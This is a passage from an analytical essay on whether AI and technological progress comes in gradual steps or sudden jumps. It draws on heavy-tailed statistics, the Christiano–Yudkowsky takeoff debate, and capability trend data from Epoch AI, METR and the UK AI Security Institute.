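Two innovations thus account for 88 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and many small improvements could account for the difference. Even if they accounted for all of it, the two large innovations would still make up more than 70 percent of the full gain.

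The extrapolation is a more serious weakness. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers inside a network), and the computing budget assumed for 2023 is about a million times larger than the one at which the fitted curves begin. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the designs by 25 percent in either direction, the two innovations kept a majority share. They acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow that difference. The study stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the later work on training models to reason.

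If the result holds, Hanson's picture of many small improvements is wrong about where most of this efficiency came from. It may still be right that progress was gradual, because the Transformer's gains were spread over many years. Its advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and grew to 352-fold as developers' computing budgets increased, by about fourfold a year for notable models.

This also makes the rate of progress depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers, all with a refinement that doubles their efficiency. The series seems to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient. A list of yearly steps from the first comparison would suggest steady invention, though most of the growth came from using an old invention,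 the Transformer, at a larger scale.

An innovation of this kind is hard to recognise early, because it may look unimpressive in a small experiment. It also limits what a sudden burst of good ideas could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two formulas. Let A stand for the quality of algorithms, T for the computation used in training and C for the resulting capability. The usual assumption is

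C = A × T,

so that algorithms ten times as good always give ten times the capability. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where algorithms help only up to the level that the available computation can exploit. If A is 100 and T is 10, the second formula gives a capability of 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises above 100. Under the first formula, the same improvement would increase capability tenfold at once.

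The paper accepts that Gundlach and colleagues have refuted the usual assumption for past progress, but it offers another explanation for their finding. Developers may have produced algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed supply, they might have searched for other kinds of improvement and found them. If so, two innovations dominated partly because of where developers were looking.

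## Why the shape of a distribution does not settle the speed of change

A distribution describes how common different values are, not how fast they change. The Transformer was a single large innovation, but its benefits arrived over many years, so progress was fairly gradual. Conversely, a quantity can change abruptly even when all its inputs are normally distributed.

### Differences between people and changes over time

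Write the height of person i in year t as

h = mₜ + dᵢ,

where mₜ is the average height that year and dᵢ is the person's difference from it. A bell curve of heights describes the d's. The speed of change is mₜ − mₜ₋₁, and the d's place no limit on it. Average height could stand still for a century, creep up by a millimetre a year or leap by 5 cm from one generation to the next, and a survey in any single year could still find the same perfect bell curve.

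Most of the evidence for the first premise of the argument from bell curves comes from surveys of this kind, which compare people or objects at one time. The second premise is about successive steps, so testing it requires records over time, such as Farmer and Lafond's yearly cost data. Citation counts have the same limitation as heights, because they show how one year's papers differ from each other but not how far the field moved that year.

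The two kinds of distribution are connected when progress consists of finding better and better examples in a fixed population. Suppose the quality of research projects is normally distributed. The best of 100 projects will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.8, so doing a hundred times as many projects adds only about 1.3 standard deviations. If quality instead follows a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the best of 10,000 is typically more than 20 times as good as the best of 100. A normal distribution would therefore slow progress, but only while the population stays the same, because a new method that improves every later project shifts the whole distribution.

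### A hundred steps

Even when the distribution of steps is known and never changes, its shape affects how evenly progress arrives more than it affects the total. For example, two series could each have 100 independent steps drawn from a distribution with a mean of 3. The first distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is a power law with a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5.

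| | Normal steps | Power-law steps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 300 | 300 |
| Typical size of the largest step | 5.5 | 28 |
| Its share of the expected total | 1.8% | 9% |
| Chance that some step exceeds 100 | practically zero | 1 in 11 |
| Chance that the total exceeds 600 | about 1 in 10¹⁹⁷ | about 1 in 53 |

The average speed is the same in both series, but the power-law series depends much more on its largest step. An extreme total usually comes from one enormous step, a rule that mathematicians call the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, write it as

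P(x₁ + … + xₙ > X) ≈ P(largest xᵢ > X) for large X.

The right-hand side is about n times the chance that a single step exceeds X, which is nX^(−α) for a power law with a minimum of 1.

At moderate values of X, the ordinary steps also contribute a lot, so it is more accurate to subtract the average first, as in a 1969 theorem by A. Nagaev that Zwart presents in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks*. For the power-law series to exceed its expected total of 300 by another 300, it needs one step of at least 303, which is 300 above the average step of 3. The chance is about 100 × 303^(−1.5), or 1 in 53.

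Two steps that each exceed the average by 150 would also be enough. There are 4,950 pairs of steps, but the chance that both steps in a given pair are that large is only about 1 in 3.6 million. An extreme total is therefore roughly 14 times as likely to come from one step of the larger size as from two of the smaller.

With normal steps, by contrast, a high total usually comes from many steps being slightly above average. A total of 330 is three standard deviations above the mean and occurs about once in 741 series. For one step to supply the extra 30, it would have to lie 30 of its own standard deviations above its average, which is vastly less likely than the steps averaging 3.3 instead of 3. Zwart says that rare events happen through catastrophes when tails are heavy and through conspiracies when they are light, and both words appear in the title of *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential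 Distributions* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022). Earthquake deaths follow the catastrophe pattern. By official estimates, about 316,000 of the roughly 321,000 people killed by earthquakes in 2010 died in a single earthquake in Haiti.

The period before a big jump can look ordinary. According to the paper *The principle of a single big jump*, a random walk with heavy-tailed steps typically reaches an extreme height by following its average path except for one very large step.

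### Where the single-jump rule stops working

The rule holds for power laws with any tail index, log-normals and stretched exponentials, so it doesn't require infinite variance. Vezzani and colleagues point out that it applies even when the central limit theorem makes ordinary totals approximately normal, because it describes only totals far outside the ordinary range.

*Large deviations for random walks under subexponentiality* (Denisov, Dieker and Shneer, 2008) calculates how far above the mean a total must be before one large step explains it, rather than many small ones. For power-law steps with a tail index α above 2, the threshold is about √((α − 2) ln n) standard deviations, where n is the number of steps. With an index of 4, that is 3 standard deviations for 100 steps and 5.3 for a million. For log-normal steps, the total has to be well beyond ln n standard deviations, which is 4.6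 for 100 steps and 13.8 for a million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formulas describe the limit of very many steps. But they show that a log-normal series can have a heavy tail and still produce most of its fairly high totals through many small contributions.

Dependence between the steps can also break the rule. If two steps are always equal, a total above 600 requires both to exceed 300, so neither is responsible alone. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) examines how strong the dependence can be before the rule fails. In one of its examples, a single jump explains only some of the extreme totals.

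The rule also fails if something limits the size of a step. Zwart discusses an insurance problem in which the total loss must exceed *a* but no single claim can exceed *b*. An extreme loss then takes *a*/*b* large claims, rounded up. If no step in the power-law series could exceed the average by more than 200, exceeding the expected total by 300 would usually take two very large steps and would be far less likely. In technology, the available money, materials or computing power may similarly limit what one advance can achieve.

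### Thresholds

Steady gains in one measure can cause a jump in another when they cross a threshold, as with the first transatlantic flight. Suppose a product works only if its quality is at least three standard deviations above the current mean. If quality is normally distributed, 0.13 percent of products work. The table shows how that share changes as the mean rises by one standard deviation at a time.

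| Distance from the mean up to the threshold | Share that works | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | |
| 2 | 2.3% | 17-fold |
| 1 | 16% | 7-fold |
| 0 | 50% | 3-fold |

Someone who measured quality would see steady progress, while someone who counted working products would see a 17-fold leap.

A heavy tail makes this effect weaker. For a power law with a tail index of 3, the first rise in the mean only doubles the share that works, from 1 in 69 to 1 in 34. The thin tail of the normal distribution makes extreme values rare, but also makes their frequency very sensitive to a change in the mean. A forecaster who relies on that rarity needs to be confident that the mean will not change.

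Tasks with many stages have a similar effect. Gwern notes in *Leaky Pipelines* that when a fraction of attempts fails at every stage, small differences in each stage's success rate can cause large differences in the final result. If a task has 100 stages that must all succeed, a 95 percent success rate per stage gives 0.6 percent overall, 99 percent gives 37 percent, and 99.9 percent gives 90 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent and can't be repaired. For the same reason, AI tests that count only complete successes can make gradual gains look like leaps.

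### How wide is the human range?

Each person's ability is a threshold that a machine can pass. If an ability is normally distributed, a machine two standard deviations below the human mean does better than about 2 percent of people, and a machine two above it does better than about 98 percent. Crossing those four standard deviations takes four years at one standard deviation a year, or four months at one a month. The bell curve gives the distance in human standard deviations, but not how much engineering each standard deviation takes.

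Yudkowsky thinks an AI would need very little improvement to get from an average person's intelligence to Einstein's. Scott Alexander describes his argument in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. The brains of any two people are nearly identical compared with those of different species, so the gap between an average person and Einstein should be tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, although people tend to picture the two gaps as similar. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might therefore match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

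Alexander at first found this convincing, partly because of Go. As far as he knew, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as of September 2015. By March 2016, AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. He changed his mind after reading Grace's research, which found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo.

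Grace attributes the differences in people's abilities to harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. The variation between people may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it is to build something better. Alexander doesn't think this is enough, because it doesn't explain the apparently much larger gap between a mouse and a person.

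He considers several other explanations. One is that human brains evolved for different tasks and handle chess very inefficiently, like a powerful computer running a calculator built from blocks in the game *Minecraft*. Weak players would then use only a tiny part of their brains' capacity. But driving relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for, and at the time self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Another is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall score falls in the human range. He accepts that this happens but is surprised that the average would land there so often.

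A wide range of human ability best explains his evidence. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, the least able person might score 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If an AI project reached the chimpanzee's level after five years and kept the same pace, it would need another 37.5 years to get from 50 to 200.

No such scale exists, and even with the closest substitute, the encephalisation quotient, the question is hard to settle because the answer depends on whether we subtract or divide. The quotient compares brain size with body size, and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. If we subtract, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is two and a half times the gap between mice and chimpanzees. If we divide, it is smaller, a factor of three compared with a factor of five.

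A wide human range isn't entirely reassuring either. Alexander points out that if evolution stretched intelligence so far so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. Yudkowsky's picture and the record of chess are both compatible with a perfect bell curve of human ability. They differ in how wide that curve is relative to how fast machines improve.

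### Feedback

Steps can stay normal while their mean grows. Take the earlier series of normal steps with a standard deviation of 1, but suppose that each advance makes the next one easier, so the mean step starts at 3 and rises by 5 percent every time:

stepₜ = 3 × 1.05^(t−1) + noise.

The hundredth step averages 376 instead of 3, and the expected total is about 7,800 instead of 300. Roughly half of that total comes from the last 14 steps.

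None of these steps would surprise someone who knew the current mean, since the noise rarely exceeds 3 in either direction. But a forecaster who assumed that the first step's distribution never changed would consider the hundredth step impossible, because it lies about 373 standard deviations above the original mean.

The feedback in this example may not continue. The mean could rise for 20 steps and then level off because the easy improvements have run out or a necessary resource is scarce. The spread of the noise contains no information about whether this will happen, so a forecaster has to study what makes the next advance easier or harder.

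### Phase transitions

Feedback between the parts of a system can also destroy the bell curve itself. Physicists' simplest model of a magnet shows how. Imagine 1,000 tiny magnets that each point up or down, and let m be the share pointing up minus the share pointing down. Each magnet points up with probability

(1 + tanh(Km))/2,

where K measures how strongly the magnets line up with one another. The function tanh rises with a slope of 1 near zero and then levels off at 1.

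If K is 0, each magnet points up or down independently, like a coin toss, and the number pointing up is close to normal, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 16. If K is 0.9, the number is still roughly normal, but the standard deviation rises to about 50. Chance imbalances fade in both cases, because an imbalance of m produces an average alignment of tanh(Km), which is smaller than m.

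When K passes 1, small imbalances grow instead, until m = tanh(Km). At a K of 1.1, m is about 0.5, so around 750 magnets point the same way, either up or down. An even split becomes rare, so a modest, steady increase in K has changed the distribution from one peak to two.

A standard physical argument for normal fluctuations breaks down at a phase transition, as Shalizi explains in *Central Limit Theorem(s)*. In a system at equilibrium, the probability of a large-scale state is proportional to e^S, where S is the state's entropy. Near its maximum, a smooth entropy curve is approximately a parabola, so the probabilities form a bell curve. At a phase transition the entropy can have a break or a kink, so the approximation fails. The central limit theorem also fails, because the magnets no longer provide the many effectively independent contributions it requires.

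The example shows that a long run of normal fluctuations doesn't rule out a phase transition, but it doesn't show that AI, or any other technology, will go through one. In the magnet model, the fluctuations grow as K approaches 1, and a forecaster who checked only whether they were bell-shaped would miss this warning sign.

### Smooth totals from uneven parts

Progress can be smooth even when the sizes of its steps are heavy-tailed. If the steps have a finite mean, the largest one becomes a small part of the total once there are enough of them. In the power-law series, the largest of 100 steps is typically 9 percent of the expected total. With a million steps it is typically about 0.4 percent, even though the variance is infinite and the total follows a stable distribution instead of a normal one.

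For log-normal steps, Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, give a simple way to judge how many are enough. If σ² is the variance of the logarithm, calculate

C² = e^(σ²) − 1,

which is the square of the standard deviation divided by the mean. A sum of n independent terms is reliably close to n times the mean only when n is much larger than C². Otherwise it is usually smaller, because most samples don't contain one of the rare huge values that raise the mean.

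Citations pass this test easily. Radicchi and colleagues found a common curve on which the logarithm of citations has a variance of 1.3, so C² is about 2.7. If papers were independent, the standard deviation of total citations would be 16 percent of the mean for 100 papers and 1.6 percent for 10,000. A field can therefore have papers with very unequal citation counts and a smooth yearly total, as Hanson's view of innovation requires.

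Romeo and colleagues studied a much more uneven case, the electric current that leaks through extremely thin layers of insulation. The current through each spot depends exponentially on the layer's thickness there, so small, normally distributed variations in thickness produce large, log-normally distributed variations in current. In one simulated transistor, σ is about 2.3, so a spot one standard deviation thinner than average carries ten times as much current as a spot of average thickness. By the formula for top shares, the thinnest 1 percent of spots carry about half of the total current.

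Here C² is about 200. In a very small device, one or two thin spots can carry most of the current, so two devices made in the same way may leak very different amounts. The current also typically more than doubles when the area doubles, because a larger area is more likely to include a very thin spot. In a device with a million independent spots, the total current varies by only about 1.4 percent. The larger device is more predictable because it has more spots, even though the distribution across spots is the same in both.

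Whether technical progress looks smooth therefore depends on both how many advances contribute to each year's total and how unequal they are. But when the tail index is below 1, as Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for the returns from patents, having more advances does not make progress smoother, because the largest advance grows in proportion to the total.

### A model with a few large causes

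*Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, a forum post by tailcalled, proposes a general model that combines multiplication, addition and feedback. It starts from two ways in which causes can combine. Their effects can add, as when a cup of tea and a fireplace both warm a cold person, or multiply, as when a business needs both a skilled entrepreneur and a market opportunity.

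According to tailcalled, multiplication produces a few outcomes that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The effects of these outcomes then spread and mostly add up. Occasionally they set off another multiplicative process, which can make them die out or explode. "Sparse" in the model's name refers to the small number of causes that are large enough to matter. If the model is right, looking for the main cause of an event makes sense, because most other contributors are negligible.

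The model usefully corrects the habit of assuming that an outcome with many causes must be normally distributed. But tailcalled says it applies to "everything in life", from companies and medicine to physics, and supports this with examples and an analogy to thermodynamics instead of data. *Linear Diffusion of Sparse Lognormals*, which introduces the series, goes further and blames the failings of academia and much of society on neglect of the idea.

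Whether a few causes dominate depends on parameters that the model doesn't specify. Suppose an outcome is the sum of 100 independent log-normal causes. With a multiplicative standard deviation of 3, the upper end of the usual range in the survey by Limpert, Stahel and Abbt, the largest cause typically supplies about 8 percent of the expected total, so the other 99 still account for most of it. With a multiplicative standard deviation of 20, the largest typically supplies roughly 40 percent of the total. Because the causes are log-normal in both cases, we would need to measure them to find out which case applies.

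The part of the model about explosions is more convincing, and it doesn't need log-normal causes. tailcalled gives the example of an epidemic, where many germs circulate without much effect until one becomes able to spread faster from person to person. If 100 people are infected and each infects 0.9 others on average, fewer than one new case is expected after 50 rounds. If each infects 1.1 others, the expected number is nearly 12,000, as long as there are enough people left to infect. A forecaster could detect the difference by measuring how many people each patient infects, but not by fitting a bell curve to the case counts of earlier outbreaks.

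## What the record of AI progress shows

In the best-known debate about sudden change in AI, Paul Christiano expected continuous progress and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected an abrupt leap. Neither argued from a bell curve. Scott Alexander summarises their exchanges in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano expected world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. If he was right, people would have a few years of obviously strange growth as a warning. He gave a faster takeoff about a one in three chance.

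One of his reasons is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine a little earlier, and a slightly worse version of a very powerful machine is still powerful. Another is that competing companies are already working hard on their AI products, so if a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will probably find it early.

Yudkowsky replies with cases in which the slightly worse version is useless. The Wright brothers succeeded by building the first plane that could fly at all, not by enlarging one that almost flew. He also points to human evolution. In Alexander's summary, the number of neurons rose about fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft.

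Christiano answers that evolution was hardly selecting for science or technology, so large gains in both were easy to make. Alexander compares this to a company that forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything. Since AI companies are already trying to make such gains, Alexander came to give the chimpanzee analogy little weight.

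The two also disagree about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky asks whether minds running a million times as fast as ours would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computer chips. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so the speed-up should build gradually.

According to the forum post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, both sides of the debate expect extremely fast progress once AI matches people at everything, but they disagree about what happens before that. The post says a technology jumps either because it can't work until every part is in place, or because so few people work on it that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row. AI has many researchers, so an abrupt change would need a threshold, such as a level of ability below which attempts at self-improvement soon stop producing gains and above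 which each improvement leads to another. Whether such a threshold exists depends on how AI works, and past progress would not show whether there is one, even if its steps fit a bell curve perfectly.

Both men could also be right, because progress can be steady on one measure and sudden on another. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal, but the year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

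### Trends in overall capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

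A straight line closely fits the scores of the thirteen reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. It typically misses by 1.2 points, about a month of progress. The fit is close partly because these scores leave out every model that didn't set a record.

On average, each of these records beat the one before by 2.2 points. The largest step, 6.0 points from o1-mini to o1, is 2.5 standard deviations above that average. This doesn't show that the steps are normally distributed, because in a sample of 12, none could be more than 3.2 standard deviations above the average, whatever the distribution. The scores are also imprecise. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.4 Pro, 156.1 to 161.2, is wider than every step except the largest.

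The arrival of reasoning models was also a step. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous record-holder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been released twelve weeks earlier. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken 13 months. It would have surprised anyone who extended that trend, but it was far smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts looked for, which would have required 60 points.

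A more recent score shows how misleading a normal distribution can be here. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The line through the 13 earlier records predicts about 168, so the score came about five months early. If scores were normally distributed around the line with the spread seen so far, the chance of a score that high would be less than 1 in 3 million. But 13 scores are too few to estimate the line and the spread precisely, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance to about 1 in 1,700.

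A change in the trend is more plausible than a one in 3 million accident. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is only one data point, and Epoch AI had just revised its scoring method, which moved stronger models' scores by about one point on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more carefully for a change of pace. For each of four measures of capability, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

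On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply, so the record shows both a jump and an acceleration. Several curves that bend steadily upwards predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate.

The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The puzzles allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

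An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated a 90 percent acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Fitting a bent line to data with a step could produce this early date, because the line has to steepen before the step to reach the higher scores after it. A jump is easy to tell from an acceleration in theory, but much harder with only a few dozen noisy scores.

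### How long a task AI can finish

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

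METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a revised set of tasks, calculates that it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has since grown about tenfold a year, doubling in less than four months. The post forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

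In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that such progress is also getting harder to measure.

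The measurements were already very noisy. METR's interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. That 13-fold range is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. Noise of this size could hide a jump of several months' progress or create the appearance of one, but it could not hide a jump of ten years' progress, which at the same pace would multiply the horizon by about a billion.

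In cybersecurity, AI soon improved faster than estimated. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Newer models then surpassed the faster projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

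Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this kind of figure comes from fitting one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one. A single jump in scores can also raise this ratio, even if the underlying pace stays the same. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year throughout, apart from one extra jump of 6 points in the middle of the final year. If the scores are spread evenly over that year, the jump adds 1.5 times its size, or 9 points a year, to the slope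 of the line fitted to them. The slope becomes 19 points a year and the ratio 1.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because adding them makes the whole recent trend steeper. Acceleration is therefore the better reading of the evidence.

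It is less clear how far this extends beyond Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish, so outsiders can't check the central estimate.

METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. If METR's guess is right, the speed-up is an early sign of the feedback that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about, and so far it has built up gradually, as Christiano expected.

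If progress ran at twice the old pace, a forecaster who assumed the old average step size would be a year behind after twelve months.

### A network that no model could break into

AISI also tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, and these results changed suddenly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use.

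The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

Other tests show a smaller difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table includes the two models' scores on Epoch AI's index and the results that the security company Irregular published in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

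| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network, completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 161 | 169 |

Eight points on the index is about seven months of progress at the trend rate for reasoning models. Success rates roughly doubled on most of Irregular's tests and more than quadrupled on the easy challenges. These are large improvements, but they are not jumps from never succeeding to always succeeding.

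Results on AISI's network exaggerate the change because a run counts only if the model completes every step. AISI reported that on an earlier, easier network with 32 steps, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts but got through 22 steps on average. A model that reliably completed 20 steps would have scored zero.

Because there were few runs, the reversal may also have been less complete than the results suggest. A model that succeeds 76 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. If Sol made ten attempts, a success rate of 26 percent would still give it a 5 percent chance of failing every time.

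The result does show that GPT-6 Astra could do something unaided and reliably that Sol could not, and that threshold matters to people who defend real networks. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before, so the models may be working in a new way as well as scoring higher.

But the pass rate doesn't measure how far ability rose. The pass rate increased enormously from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, then stayed the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, because both Astra models have perfect records on this network. Yet between those two models, the median time to break in fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168.

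### Why an ability can appear suddenly

Researchers had reported tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models failed completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these sudden abilities were mostly an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, such as giving credit only when an answer matched the correct one exactly. Most of the reported cases relied on scores of this kind. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement in arithmetic became smooth.

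Later work showed that a better metric removes some sudden changes but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, even on a continuous score.

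Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained many small models of each size on tasks such as counting, varying only the seed, a number that determines the random settings from which training starts. They then tested the models on longer sequences than those used in training. At some sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that mostly succeeded and one of models that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of models in each cluster shifted gradually.

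This can look like a leap. Suppose that successful models score 90 percent and unsuccessful ones 10 percent. If making the models larger raises the share that succeed from 40 to 60 percent, the average score rises only from 42 to 58, but the median score rises from 10 to 90. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 36 percent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and a 16 percent chance of the reverse.

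Two clusters are far from a bell curve, and almost no actual model falls near their average. Zhao and colleagues found signs of similar variation when they tested language models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It is hard to find out whether the largest models behave this way, because training one costs too much for developers to repeat it with dozens of random seeds.

A sudden change in each skill can also be compatible with smooth progress overall. Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model learns each skill either completely or not at all, starting with the most common. The chance that a piece of text requires the kth most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a power law. If each missing skill causes the same amount of error when a text requires it, then after n skills the remaining avoidable loss is proportional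 to

Σ k^(−(α+1)) over all k > n, or approximately n^(−α)/α.

Dividing the next skill's contribution by this total shows that learning it removes about α/n of the remaining loss. With an α of 0.5 and 1,000 skills already learned, that is 0.05 percent, which is too little to notice, so the curve looks smooth. At this α, quadrupling the number of skills learned halves the remaining loss. If there were only ten skills, all equally common, each would remove a tenth of the original loss and the curve would look like a staircase.

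A heavy tail therefore makes overall progress smooth in this model, because no single rare skill affects the overall loss much. Any particular skill would still appear suddenly, and the overall loss would not show beforehand that it was coming.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial set of puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. A small network learned individual puzzles abruptly while its average loss fell smoothly. Their evidence for language models was less direct. In 2024, Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues published *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, which derives formulas for a simplified version. The formulas closely matched how a small network learned, but each skill followed an S-shaped curve instead of a vertical step. Real skills may also depend on one another, as when an exam question requires both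 algebra and careful reading, and this makes the order and timing of learning harder to predict.

### Log-normal doubling times in AI 2027

The choice of distribution affects forecasts when the pace of progress is uncertain. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, came with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version extrapolated METR's time horizons and drew uncertain quantities, including the doubling time, from log-normal distributions.

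To see the effect of this choice in a simplified example, suppose AI needs ten more doublings of its horizon, and a forecaster is 80 percent sure that the doubling time is between 2 and 8 months. Both a normal and a log-normal distribution can match that range.

| | Normal | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for ten doublings | 50 months | 40 months |
| Chance of taking less than 15 months | 1 in 15 | 1 in 29 |
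| Chance of taking more than ten years | 1 in 720 | 1 in 47 |

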